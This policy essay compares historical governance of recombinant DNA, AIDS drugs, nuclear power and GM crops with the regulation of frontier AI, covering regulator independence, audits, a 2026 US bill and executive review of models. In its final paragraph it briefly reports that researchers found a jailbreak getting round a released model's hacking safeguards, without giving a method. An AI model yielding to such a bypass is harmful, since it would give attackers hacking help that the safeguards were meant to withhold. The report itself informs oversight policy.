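In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus. In 1971 a colleague telephoned to object that the virus caused tumours in small animals and that the bacteria used in such work live in the human gut. By 1974 Berg and others were worried enough to ask scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments, and they did.

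About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg drew up the final invitation list himself, and that 16 journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Lawyers warned the scientists that the government would insist on a say. In response, the scientists united behind the final statement, and only four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he had not seen the wording.

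The statement matched each class of experiment to precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened organisms that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, after further study had suggested that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous. Fredrickson is not a neutral witness, since he ran the NIH for most of this period, but even he describes the years after Asilomar as an angry struggle. The scientists had not persuaded people outside the meeting, even though they had made cautious rules and revised them as they learned more.

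### A citizens' court in Cambridge

Harvard wanted a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned of the plan from a newspaper story in June 1976 and called public hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months.

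The city manager, James Sullivan, had to appoint a review board, and he chose residents, including a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital, a former mayor, a nurse and a specialist in infectious diseases. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a board of scientists because scientists had started the dispute and most of them already had a view. He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals.

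The board met twice a week for four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the board as a "citizens' court" that wanted proof of safety beyond all reasonable doubt. No new kind of research could have met that standard if the board had applied it literally. In practice, the members seem to have asked which extra precautions would make the risk acceptable.

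They unanimously recommended allowing P3 research, and the council agreed 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added to them. Laboratories had to use weakened organisms for P3 work, test them for antibiotic resistance and monitor whether any survived in workers' bodies. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community. The ordinance banned research that required stricter containment than P3 and set up a standing city committee to inspect laboratories. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, that committee had to approve the change.

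David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed. But George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the argument, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

The ordinance later helped the industry it restricted. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, an investor warned it about Cambridge's rules. Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, partly because, as an internal document put it, "the battle […] has been fought" there. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up when 200 residents came to question the plan. Scheffler reports that ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own ordinances by 2024.

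Some participants go further. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), a former councillor who became a property developer for the industry credits the settled rules with making Cambridge the place to go. That probably overstates their effect, since companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and a second major cluster grew up around San Francisco, where some firms chose towns with looser rules. But the ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away, which its opponents had feared it would do.

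The board also missed the risk that someone might deliberately use the technique to do harm. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early experiments, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents.

### AIDS activists and the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. In the 1980s, many people with AIDS expected to die before the clinical trials finished. In October 1988, members of the protest group ACT UP surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access. Activists also learned how trials work, with statisticians as mentors, and forced their way into the meetings where researchers designed them, according to The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*.

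They won two main changes. Under the "parallel track", companies could give an unapproved drug to patients who were not in a trial. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA formalised in 1992, a company could sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

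Some activists soon had doubts about the bargain. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* looks back at ddI, a drug that 16,000 people took through the parallel track from 1989. Trial results in 1992 showed a modest benefit and a rare but fatal side effect. The group thinks a much larger trial would have given the answer in six months instead of three years.

Daniel Carpenter, who helped devise the strict test for regulatory capture, measured how patient groups affected drug approvals more generally. After adjusting for clinical differences between drugs, he found in 2002 that the FDA decided faster on drugs for diseases that received more media coverage and whose richest patient organisation was wealthier. The number of patient organisations also affected the speed of decisions, though not in simple proportion. Changes in which party controlled Congress or the presidency had no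 visible effect.

Carpenter argues that the agency acts to protect its reputation. Approving a harmful drug is a visible mistake, so reviewers prefer to wait. The public rarely notices the patients who suffer during the delay, unless those patients organise and attract reporters. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he says arthritis drugs were approved faster than asthma drugs, although asthma kills more people. Arthritis sufferers tend to be older, richer and politically active, while asthma often affects the young and poor. Severity also mattered, as drugs for diseases that keep people in hospital longer were approved faster.

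These reviewers are not elected, but publicity still affected their decisions. Experts who are protected from voters can therefore still come under pressure, and that protection may leave them most exposed to the groups that are best at getting publicity.

The pressure also favoured whichever drug came first. Activists pushed less hard after the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, and later drugs that were arguably better took longer to approve, at least until 1992. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. They attribute up to 70% of large companies' speed advantage to the benefit of coming first and to the FDA's familiarity with those companies, and found no consistent sign that political clout explained it. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New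 Drugs*, found that staffing also mattered, with reviews getting 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff.

Accelerated approval is now used mostly for cancer drugs, which also provide the best evidence of how it has turned out. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated how early access affected about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people.

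| Early access to cancer drugs approved 2012–2020 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Patients whose drug was shown to prolong survival for that use | 45% |
| Patients whose drug was later withdrawn for that use | 17% |
| Years of life gained | 76,164 |
| Share of those years from the three most successful approvals | 68% |
| Extra cost to Medicare per year of life gained | $263,371 |

Patients might also want benefits other than survival. In *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, To, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most of the drugs they studied had better outcomes than existing treatments. Some of the researchers work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs.

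The promised confirmatory trials have been the weak part of accelerated approval. Nearly half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, according to research that Naci and colleagues cite. Drugs with weaker evidence also stayed provisional for longer. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, the median time to full approval was 2.15 years for drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit and 3.70 years for the others. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over these trials in 2022, thirty years after the original rule.

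### Nuclear power: a promoter becomes a regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to keep it safe. By the late 1960s, critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. J. Samuel Walker, the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, describes the conflict in *Containing the Atom* (1992).

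Opponents challenged individual reactors at licensing hearings. They also sued the commission, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that it had failed to take environmental law seriously. In 1972 and 1973, at long hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor core, opponents' lawyers cross-examined the commission's own engineers. Some admitted that they doubted the official safety criteria.

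Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. It did this partly because of the critics and partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, the government wanted a single agency for energy research.

Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential inquiry found that the NRC had kept some of its predecessor's promotional attitude. The NRC then imposed many new requirements, and the industry set up its own inspection body. No American commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since, but it is hard to say how much the regulator, the industry's inspectors or better-trained operators contributed to that.

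Critics think the NRC became too strict. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* notes that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the licensing process of 1989. But the NRC licensed more than a dozen reactors under that process, and their owners abandoned all but two, mainly because of construction costs and cheap natural gas. Regulation does raise construction costs. However, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of their rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour, only some of which result from regulation.

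The NRC now faces political pressure to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to update its mission so that it does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to cut red tape and set firm deadlines. The NRC (2026) says it has sped up "without sacrificing safety". In March 2026 it finished a new licensing framework for reactor designs that did not fit the old rules. Officials told Nuclear Engineering International that the framework should cut reviews to 18 months or less. The NRC has also loosened the rules for the hearings it must hold even when nobody objects to a reactor.

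It is too early to know whether these changes have made reactors less safe, because the first plants licensed under them have barely begun. The FDA's experience is a reason to watch the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that deadlines made drug approvals cluster just before the due date, and Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that drugs approved in that rush had more safety problems later. A deadline can make an expert body decide before it knows the answer if it has too few staff, and Carpenter recommended hiring more reviewers.

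### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU approved 18 genetically modified organisms between 1992 and 1998, then stopped. Many Europeans had lost faith in official reassurances about food in 1996, when the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Environmental groups campaigned against imported soya and maize, and several countries banned products the EU had already approved. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing these products. The EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, objected that the halt had "no legal basis", according to BioWorld.

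The EU set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, partly to restore trust. The Authority gives a scientific opinion on each product, the Commission proposes a decision and national governments vote. In 2004, governments needed a little over 70% of the votes, weighted by country size, to approve or reject a product. For example, if governments with 45% of the votes were in favour, 35% were against and 20% abstained, neither side had enough votes, and the Commission could then approve the product itself.

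The EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified products ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a pest-resistant sweetcorn after the governments' committee and their ministers had both failed to decide (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). Ministers deadlocked again in July over a maize that a scientific assessment had found as safe as conventional maize (official notice in Times Higher Education, 2004). A Seed World analysis of the votes from 2004 to 2015 found no qualified majority on authorising a crop. Governments did agree in June 2005 to keep national bans on products that the Commission had approved, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology.

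Expert opinions failed to settle the matter partly because critics disputed them. Lim (2004), in *Europe Still Resisting GMOs*, cites suspected adverse effects on the blood in a feeding study of a maize that the Authority's panel had called safe. The opinions also addressed only part of what people were arguing about. The Authority could judge whether a maize was safe to eat, but it had no special competence to judge whether shoppers should be able to avoid it or how much control seed companies should have over farming.

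The voting rule made things worse because a minister could please voters at home by opposing a crop or abstaining, knowing that the Commission would probably approve it anyway and take the blame. This pandering carried unusually little risk, since it often did not change the decision.

The experts look right about safety so far. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a large review by the US National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to health than conventional ones. But the campaigners won on choice, since the EU made labelling compulsory before it resumed approvals. In 2015 it also let national governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, so they could give their real reasons instead of arguing about rat studies. More than half of them introduced bans.

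### Comparing the cases

| | Formal route for pressure | Did experts have to answer it? | Could the decision be revised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | None | No; the open letter went undiscussed | Yes, as evidence came in |
| Cambridge | Hearings and a citizens' board | Yes, in testimony | Yes, through a standing committee |
| AIDS drugs | Little at first, then a place in trial design | Yes | Yes, but confirmation often came late |
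| Nuclear power | Licensing hearings, courts, Congress | Yes, under cross-examination | The rules, yes; a finished reactor, only at great expense |
| GM crops | Ministers' votes | Only on safety | Yes, but national bans persisted |

A formal route for political pressure was evidently not enough, because European ministers had one and used it to avoid deciding. Pressure did more good where experts had to explain themselves to people who had studied the subject. Cross-examination brought out engineers' doubts about reactor cooling, and AIDS activists who learned statistics came to ask for better evidence as well as faster access.

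Cambridge is the most encouraging case for democratic control, though it does not show that citizens can replace experts. The board started from rules that scientists had written, then judged them and found gaps. It also spent 100 hours on the question, far more than voters can be expected to spend. The FDA's record is more troubling for those who favor public pressure. If people are entitled to equal consideration, as Dahl argued, asthma patients should not have to wait longer for drugs because their disease gets less news coverage.

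Experts' technical judgement held up well on recombinant DNA and GM food, but less well on nuclear power while the reactor experts worked for an agency that was also supposed to promote the technology.

This comparison is not a scientific test. Three yes-or-no variables can combine in eight ways, and five cases are too few to separate their effects, especially when several of the answers are really "partly". These disputes are also famous because outsiders changed something. Historians rarely write about campaigns that officials ignored, so a hand-picked set makes pressure look more effective than it usually is. Hindsight distorts the verdicts too. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared. If Harvard's laboratory had leaked something lethal in 1980, people would now see the same 100 hours in Cambridge as amateurs being talked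 into allowing the research.

### How frontier AI differs

The most obvious difference is how fast AI changes. Cambridge could stop research for six months while its board learned the subject, and the research was much the same afterwards. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks AI models can complete would more than triple in six months, and a board that took that long would be judging a model its developer had already replaced.

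Evidence also brought most biologists closer to agreement within about three years, because they could test whether their bacteria survived outside the laboratory. AI risk experts have no equivalent experiment for catastrophe. A drug stays chemically the same after its trial and treats a known disease, but a company can update an AI model every few weeks, and customers find uses for it that nobody tested.

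Authorities had more means of control over genetic engineering, medicines and nuclear power than they have over frontier AI. The NIH could withhold grants, and a city could refuse a building permit. Frontier AI developers mostly spend private money, and a town that refuses a data centre does not keep the model out, because residents can use it when it is hosted elsewhere. Regulators can withdraw a medicine or shut down a reactor, and Austria could keep GM maize out of its fields after the EU had approved it. No government can withdraw a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

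## How independent an AI regulator should be

A regulator's independence has several parts, which lawmakers can set separately, so it can be well protected from one kind of pressure and exposed to another. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, keep their jobs whichever party wins an election, but publicity has still affected how quickly they approved drugs.

### Five parts of independence

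| Part | Setting that lets pressure in | Setting that keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| The head's job | The president or a minister can dismiss the head at will, so a private phone call may be enough | A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct |
| The budget | Legislators vote the money every year, so lobbyists can work through them | Several years' money at once, or fees |
| The mandate | A vague goal, which every interest can reargue in each case | A published test for a named danger |
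| Overruling | A minister can reverse a decision privately | Only a court, or parliament in a public vote, can reverse it |
| Publication | Results stay secret, so only insiders can press for changes | The regulator must publish results and reasons |

Charging companies fees makes a regulator less dependent on politicians but more dependent on those companies. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and it negotiates the terms with them every five years before Congress renews the fees. A levy fixed by law would avoid that negotiation.

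A precise mandate moves the political argument to when legislators write the law. Voters and reporters are more likely to be watching then than during a ruling on one model. If the mandate is only to keep AI safe, companies and campaigners will argue about what "safe" means at every ruling, and Culpepper's findings suggest that companies do better in disputes that get less public attention.

Publishing a regulator's findings helps protect it from private pressure by opening it to public pressure. A minister will struggle to get a test result softened once the original is online. But publication also helps the groups that are best at attracting reporters.

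If a regulator has a vague mandate and no duty to publish, but its head is hard to remove and its budget is guaranteed, it could serve the industry for years before anyone outside noticed. Job security and a protected budget are much less risky when the regulator also has an exact mandate and must publish its results, which is roughly the arrangement at the best-run central banks.

### Control through procedure

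Legislators who dislike a regulator's decision can try to reverse it by passing a law. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) why they often can't. Suppose AI rules range from 0 (lax) to 10 (strict), and a new law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. The House wants 7, the Senate 5 and the president 3, and they settle on 5. The regulator then enforces the law so leniently that the effective level is 4. Both chambers want to return to 5, but the president prefers 4 and vetoes their bill. The regulator could have picked any level from 3 to 7, and at least one of the three would have blocked any change.

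Legislators do better to control a regulator in advance, through the procedures it must follow. They can make it announce a rule, take comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, which gives interested groups time to complain to Congress. They can also set the burden of proof. When a model's safety is in doubt, it will be refused if the company must prove it safe, but released if the regulator must prove it dangerous. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call this stacking the deck. The procedures keep favouring the groups that won when the law was passed, even after the legislators who wrote them have left.

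The theory may overstate how well legislators can use procedures to control agencies. Steven Balla studied Medicare's new fees for doctors in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) and found little sign that the comment process favoured the doctors Congress had meant to help.

### Inspections and alarms

Procedures also fail if nobody notices when officials or companies break them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways to detect violations. In a "police patrol", overseers regularly inspect a sample of decisions. With a "fire alarm", they give outsiders information and a way to complain, and investigate only when somebody does. Legislators usually prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they spend time checking officials who have done nothing wrong, while answering a complaint pleases a voter.

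Alarms are harder to rely on for frontier AI, since outsiders cannot see how companies use their models internally. Suppose developers put models to 200 new internal uses a year, and 10 of these have a serious fault. Inspectors who check 20 uses at random will find one fault on average. If employees notice six of the faults and report half of those, alarms reveal three. But if fear of dismissal means employees report only one in ten of the faults they notice, alarms reveal 0.6 on average, fewer than the inspectors find.

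Warnings from inside AI companies depend heavily on whistleblower protection. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and California's frontier safety law also protects employees who report dangers.

Incident reporting relies on companies to disclose their own problems. A company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report, and a regulator that punishes companies for reporting will encourage them to monitor less. American aviation avoids this problem by letting pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

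Audits can find faults that nobody has reported, though auditors depend on the company for access. Audits and incident reporting probably work best together, with a report leading to an immediate audit.

### Three bodies at the end of 2026

The US federal government has begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), and the American body, CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government, and the EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models.

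| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the head's job | Commerce Department | Science ministry | European Commission |
| Who sets the budget | Congress, every year | The ministry | The Commission, within the EU budget |
| Source of the mandate | Executive decisions | Ministers' decisions | The AI Act |
| Who can overrule it | Commerce Secretary, White House | Ministers | The Commission; EU courts |
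| What it must publish | No statutory duty | No statutory duty | A list of the models under the strictest rules |

None of the three has a head with a fixed term that politicians must respect. The two national institutes have little formal power to protect, since both depend mainly on companies' consent, but politicians can still suppress their findings or change their work. In February 2025, for example, the British government did not need a vote in Parliament to replace "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and announce that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

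CAISI is the most exposed. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a larger CAISI that could test for extreme dangers would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). But if CAISI gets more money because an administration approves of it, it could lose that money when the approval ends.

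In June, reports emerged that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that outside researchers and businesses relied on the results, especially those on security flaws in Chinese models. CAISI's website carries an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June, so any ban either had exceptions or did not last. A statutory duty to publish would have made such an order unlawful.

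CAISI's mandate also has a conflict like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI evaluates American models for dangers to national security, but it also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. An unfavourable test result could make it harder for CAISI to argue against such regulation.

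The AI Office is better protected because its mandate comes from a statute, and companies can challenge its fines in court. EU law forbids commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. But the Office is a department of the Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a trade dispute could slow down a case against an American developer even if no government told them to.

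### What American courts allow

Congress can no longer copy the usual model of an independent regulator, a board whose members the president may dismiss only for good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. Issuing binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing companies in federal court count as executive power. An AI regulator with real authority would do at least one of these.

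The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from being fired at will by the president. On the same day, it upheld that protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI regulator would lack. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

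The ruling leaves Congress several ways to limit a president's influence:

- It can require the Senate to confirm the head.
- It can impose procedures, such as public comment and written reasons.
- It can stop a board from acting unless enough members are present.
- It can require more than a simple majority for a decision.

If a five-member board has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act, that party needs a vote from the other side. But if the president dismisses the two minority members, the board cannot act at all. This paralysis would block every release if companies need the board's approval to release a model, but allow every release if the board has to step in to stop one. Congress would need to choose that default as carefully as the voting rule.

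The Court also left open whether Congress may limit the dismissal of "inferior officers", who work under another official appointed with the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had twice allowed such limits for some of these officers, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts those decisions in doubt.

Protecting an agency's head from dismissal by the president is more likely to be lawful if the agency only tests AI models and publishes the results, particularly if Congress puts it in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. The trade-off is that he cannot enforce laws. An AI evaluator set up the same way could tell voters how officials' decisions had turned out, which is the role Maskin and Tirole suggest for an independent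 body, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model.

Another ruling changed who decides what a regulator's mandate means. For 40 years, federal courts accepted a regulator's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still treat the regulator's view as evidence.

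Suppose a law banned releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of enabling a cyberattack, but did not say whether sharing a model with a few partners counts as releasing it. A judge would decide whether it does. But the regulator's finding that the model could break into hospital software would normally stand if good evidence supported it. Congress may also expressly tell a regulator to define a term, and then judges only check that the definition stays within reasonable limits.

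*Slaughter* increases presidents' control over regulators, and *Loper Bright* increases judges' control. Under both rulings, Congress can still write an exact test into law, have experts apply it and require them to publish the results. But the rulings make a vague mandate riskier, because the president can instruct whoever interprets it and a judge can later reject the interpretation.

### Private auditors under public supervision

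People outside government could do some of the work. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private firms would compete to design ways of achieving them, and every AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed firm. The government would check the results and revoke the licences of firms whose clients did badly.

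The plan is meant to solve two problems. Governments struggle to hire enough experts, and companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody else. A private regulator could pay market salaries and change its methods quickly, but it would lose its business if it failed to meet public goals.

The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies, which depended on fees from the sellers of mortgage securities, gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators cannot gain by being lenient if the government measures outcomes and withdraws the licences of those that fall short. Competition would then reward regulators that met the goal more cheaply.

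An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports part of this reply. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of some 470 factories for a system in which auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

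Auditors are harder to police when the risk is a catastrophe. An inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but a regulator cannot measure a developer's rate of catastrophes when there have been none. It can repeat a sample of the auditor's tests, which catches false results but not badly chosen tests. The threat to withdraw an auditor's licence is also less believable in a small market, because if two firms audit every leading developer, closing one gives the other a monopoly.

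### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would adopt a version of this system that divides developers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report publicly on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
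| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance; report regularly on dangers from internal use |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether safeguards are adequate |

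The annual audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier has the harder job of deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

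This is the same calculation as in the hypothetical hospital software case, where staff and voters reached opposite decisions because they valued the harm differently. Two honest verifiers could disagree in the same way, and the developer could hire the one with the lower figure. Congress could reduce such disagreement by deciding how to value deaths and closed hospitals, or by requiring the regulator to set those values in a published rule.

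The bill provides some protection against lenient verifiers. All verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The government can order a repeat assessment, much like the rechecks in Gujarat, and must withdraw a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The GAO would report every year on whether the verification market was competitive and independent. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. This immunity may persuade firms to take on the risky work of verification, but it also removes a strong reason for them to be careful.

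The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. It also stacks the deck against wider coverage by letting the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. If better methods allowed developers to build a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could bring it under the law.

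Under the US bill, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who chose to take part could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of most duties. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in revenue. At the maximum daily rate, US fines for a single violation would take almost five years to reach that amount.

Only the Commerce Secretary could order a model stopped, and would have to find that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, publish it with any necessary redactions and notify Congress within three days. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders would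 be the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk.

These procedures are much better at exposing a wrongful order than a wrongful failure to act. A verifier who finds an imminent danger must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to respond or explain why not. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order replaced it. With an election a month away, a Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market until after the vote, or ignore a warning about a friendly company's model, and no judge would rule on the evidence before then.

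### After the midterms

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July 2026 and had taken no further action on it by September. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which the House Democrats' AI commission opposed within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

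The Democrats' victory in November made a stronger law more likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass one in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The morning after the election, he thought Democrats might win 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. He also expected legislators to fear the industry's campaign groups less. The bill would still need President Trump's signature, which Hashim thought possible but far from certain.

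The Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI.

Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, is already revising it. Trahan (2026) writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers and require companies to report near misses. It would also let the government order specific corrections or pause a model whenever a developer failed to deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

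Evaluators inside a company would monitor it constantly, and near misses would give the regulator evidence before a disaster. But the wider power to pause models makes the regulator's independence more important. If the Commerce Secretary keeps the final decision, the revised bill would give more power to an official whom the president can dismiss at any time. A modest fix that *Slaughter* still allows would be to require the Secretary to answer each verifier's warning in writing, with a copy to Congress.

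## Government by discretion: US review of AI models in 2026

Discretion is the power to decide case by case without having to follow published rules. Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test. The rule would block a model that scores 61% but has excellent safeguards, and allow one that scores 59% and has none. An official with discretion could get both cases right, but could also approve a friend's model that scored 75%, and nobody could show that this broke a rule.

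In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration decided at its own discretion when two American companies could release their best models. A cabinet secretary and a few White House offices made the decisions, so this was not expert-led governance. It was not quite democratic control either, because although these officials answered to an elected president, voters never heard the reasons for the decisions and so could not judge them.

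### From a voluntary order to a recall

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. According to The Next Web, in May the White House had scrapped an earlier draft that proposed 90 days of compulsory testing. The final order set up only a voluntary review, to take place before developers shared a model with "other trusted partners". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long such partners can have exclusive access to a model.

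On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

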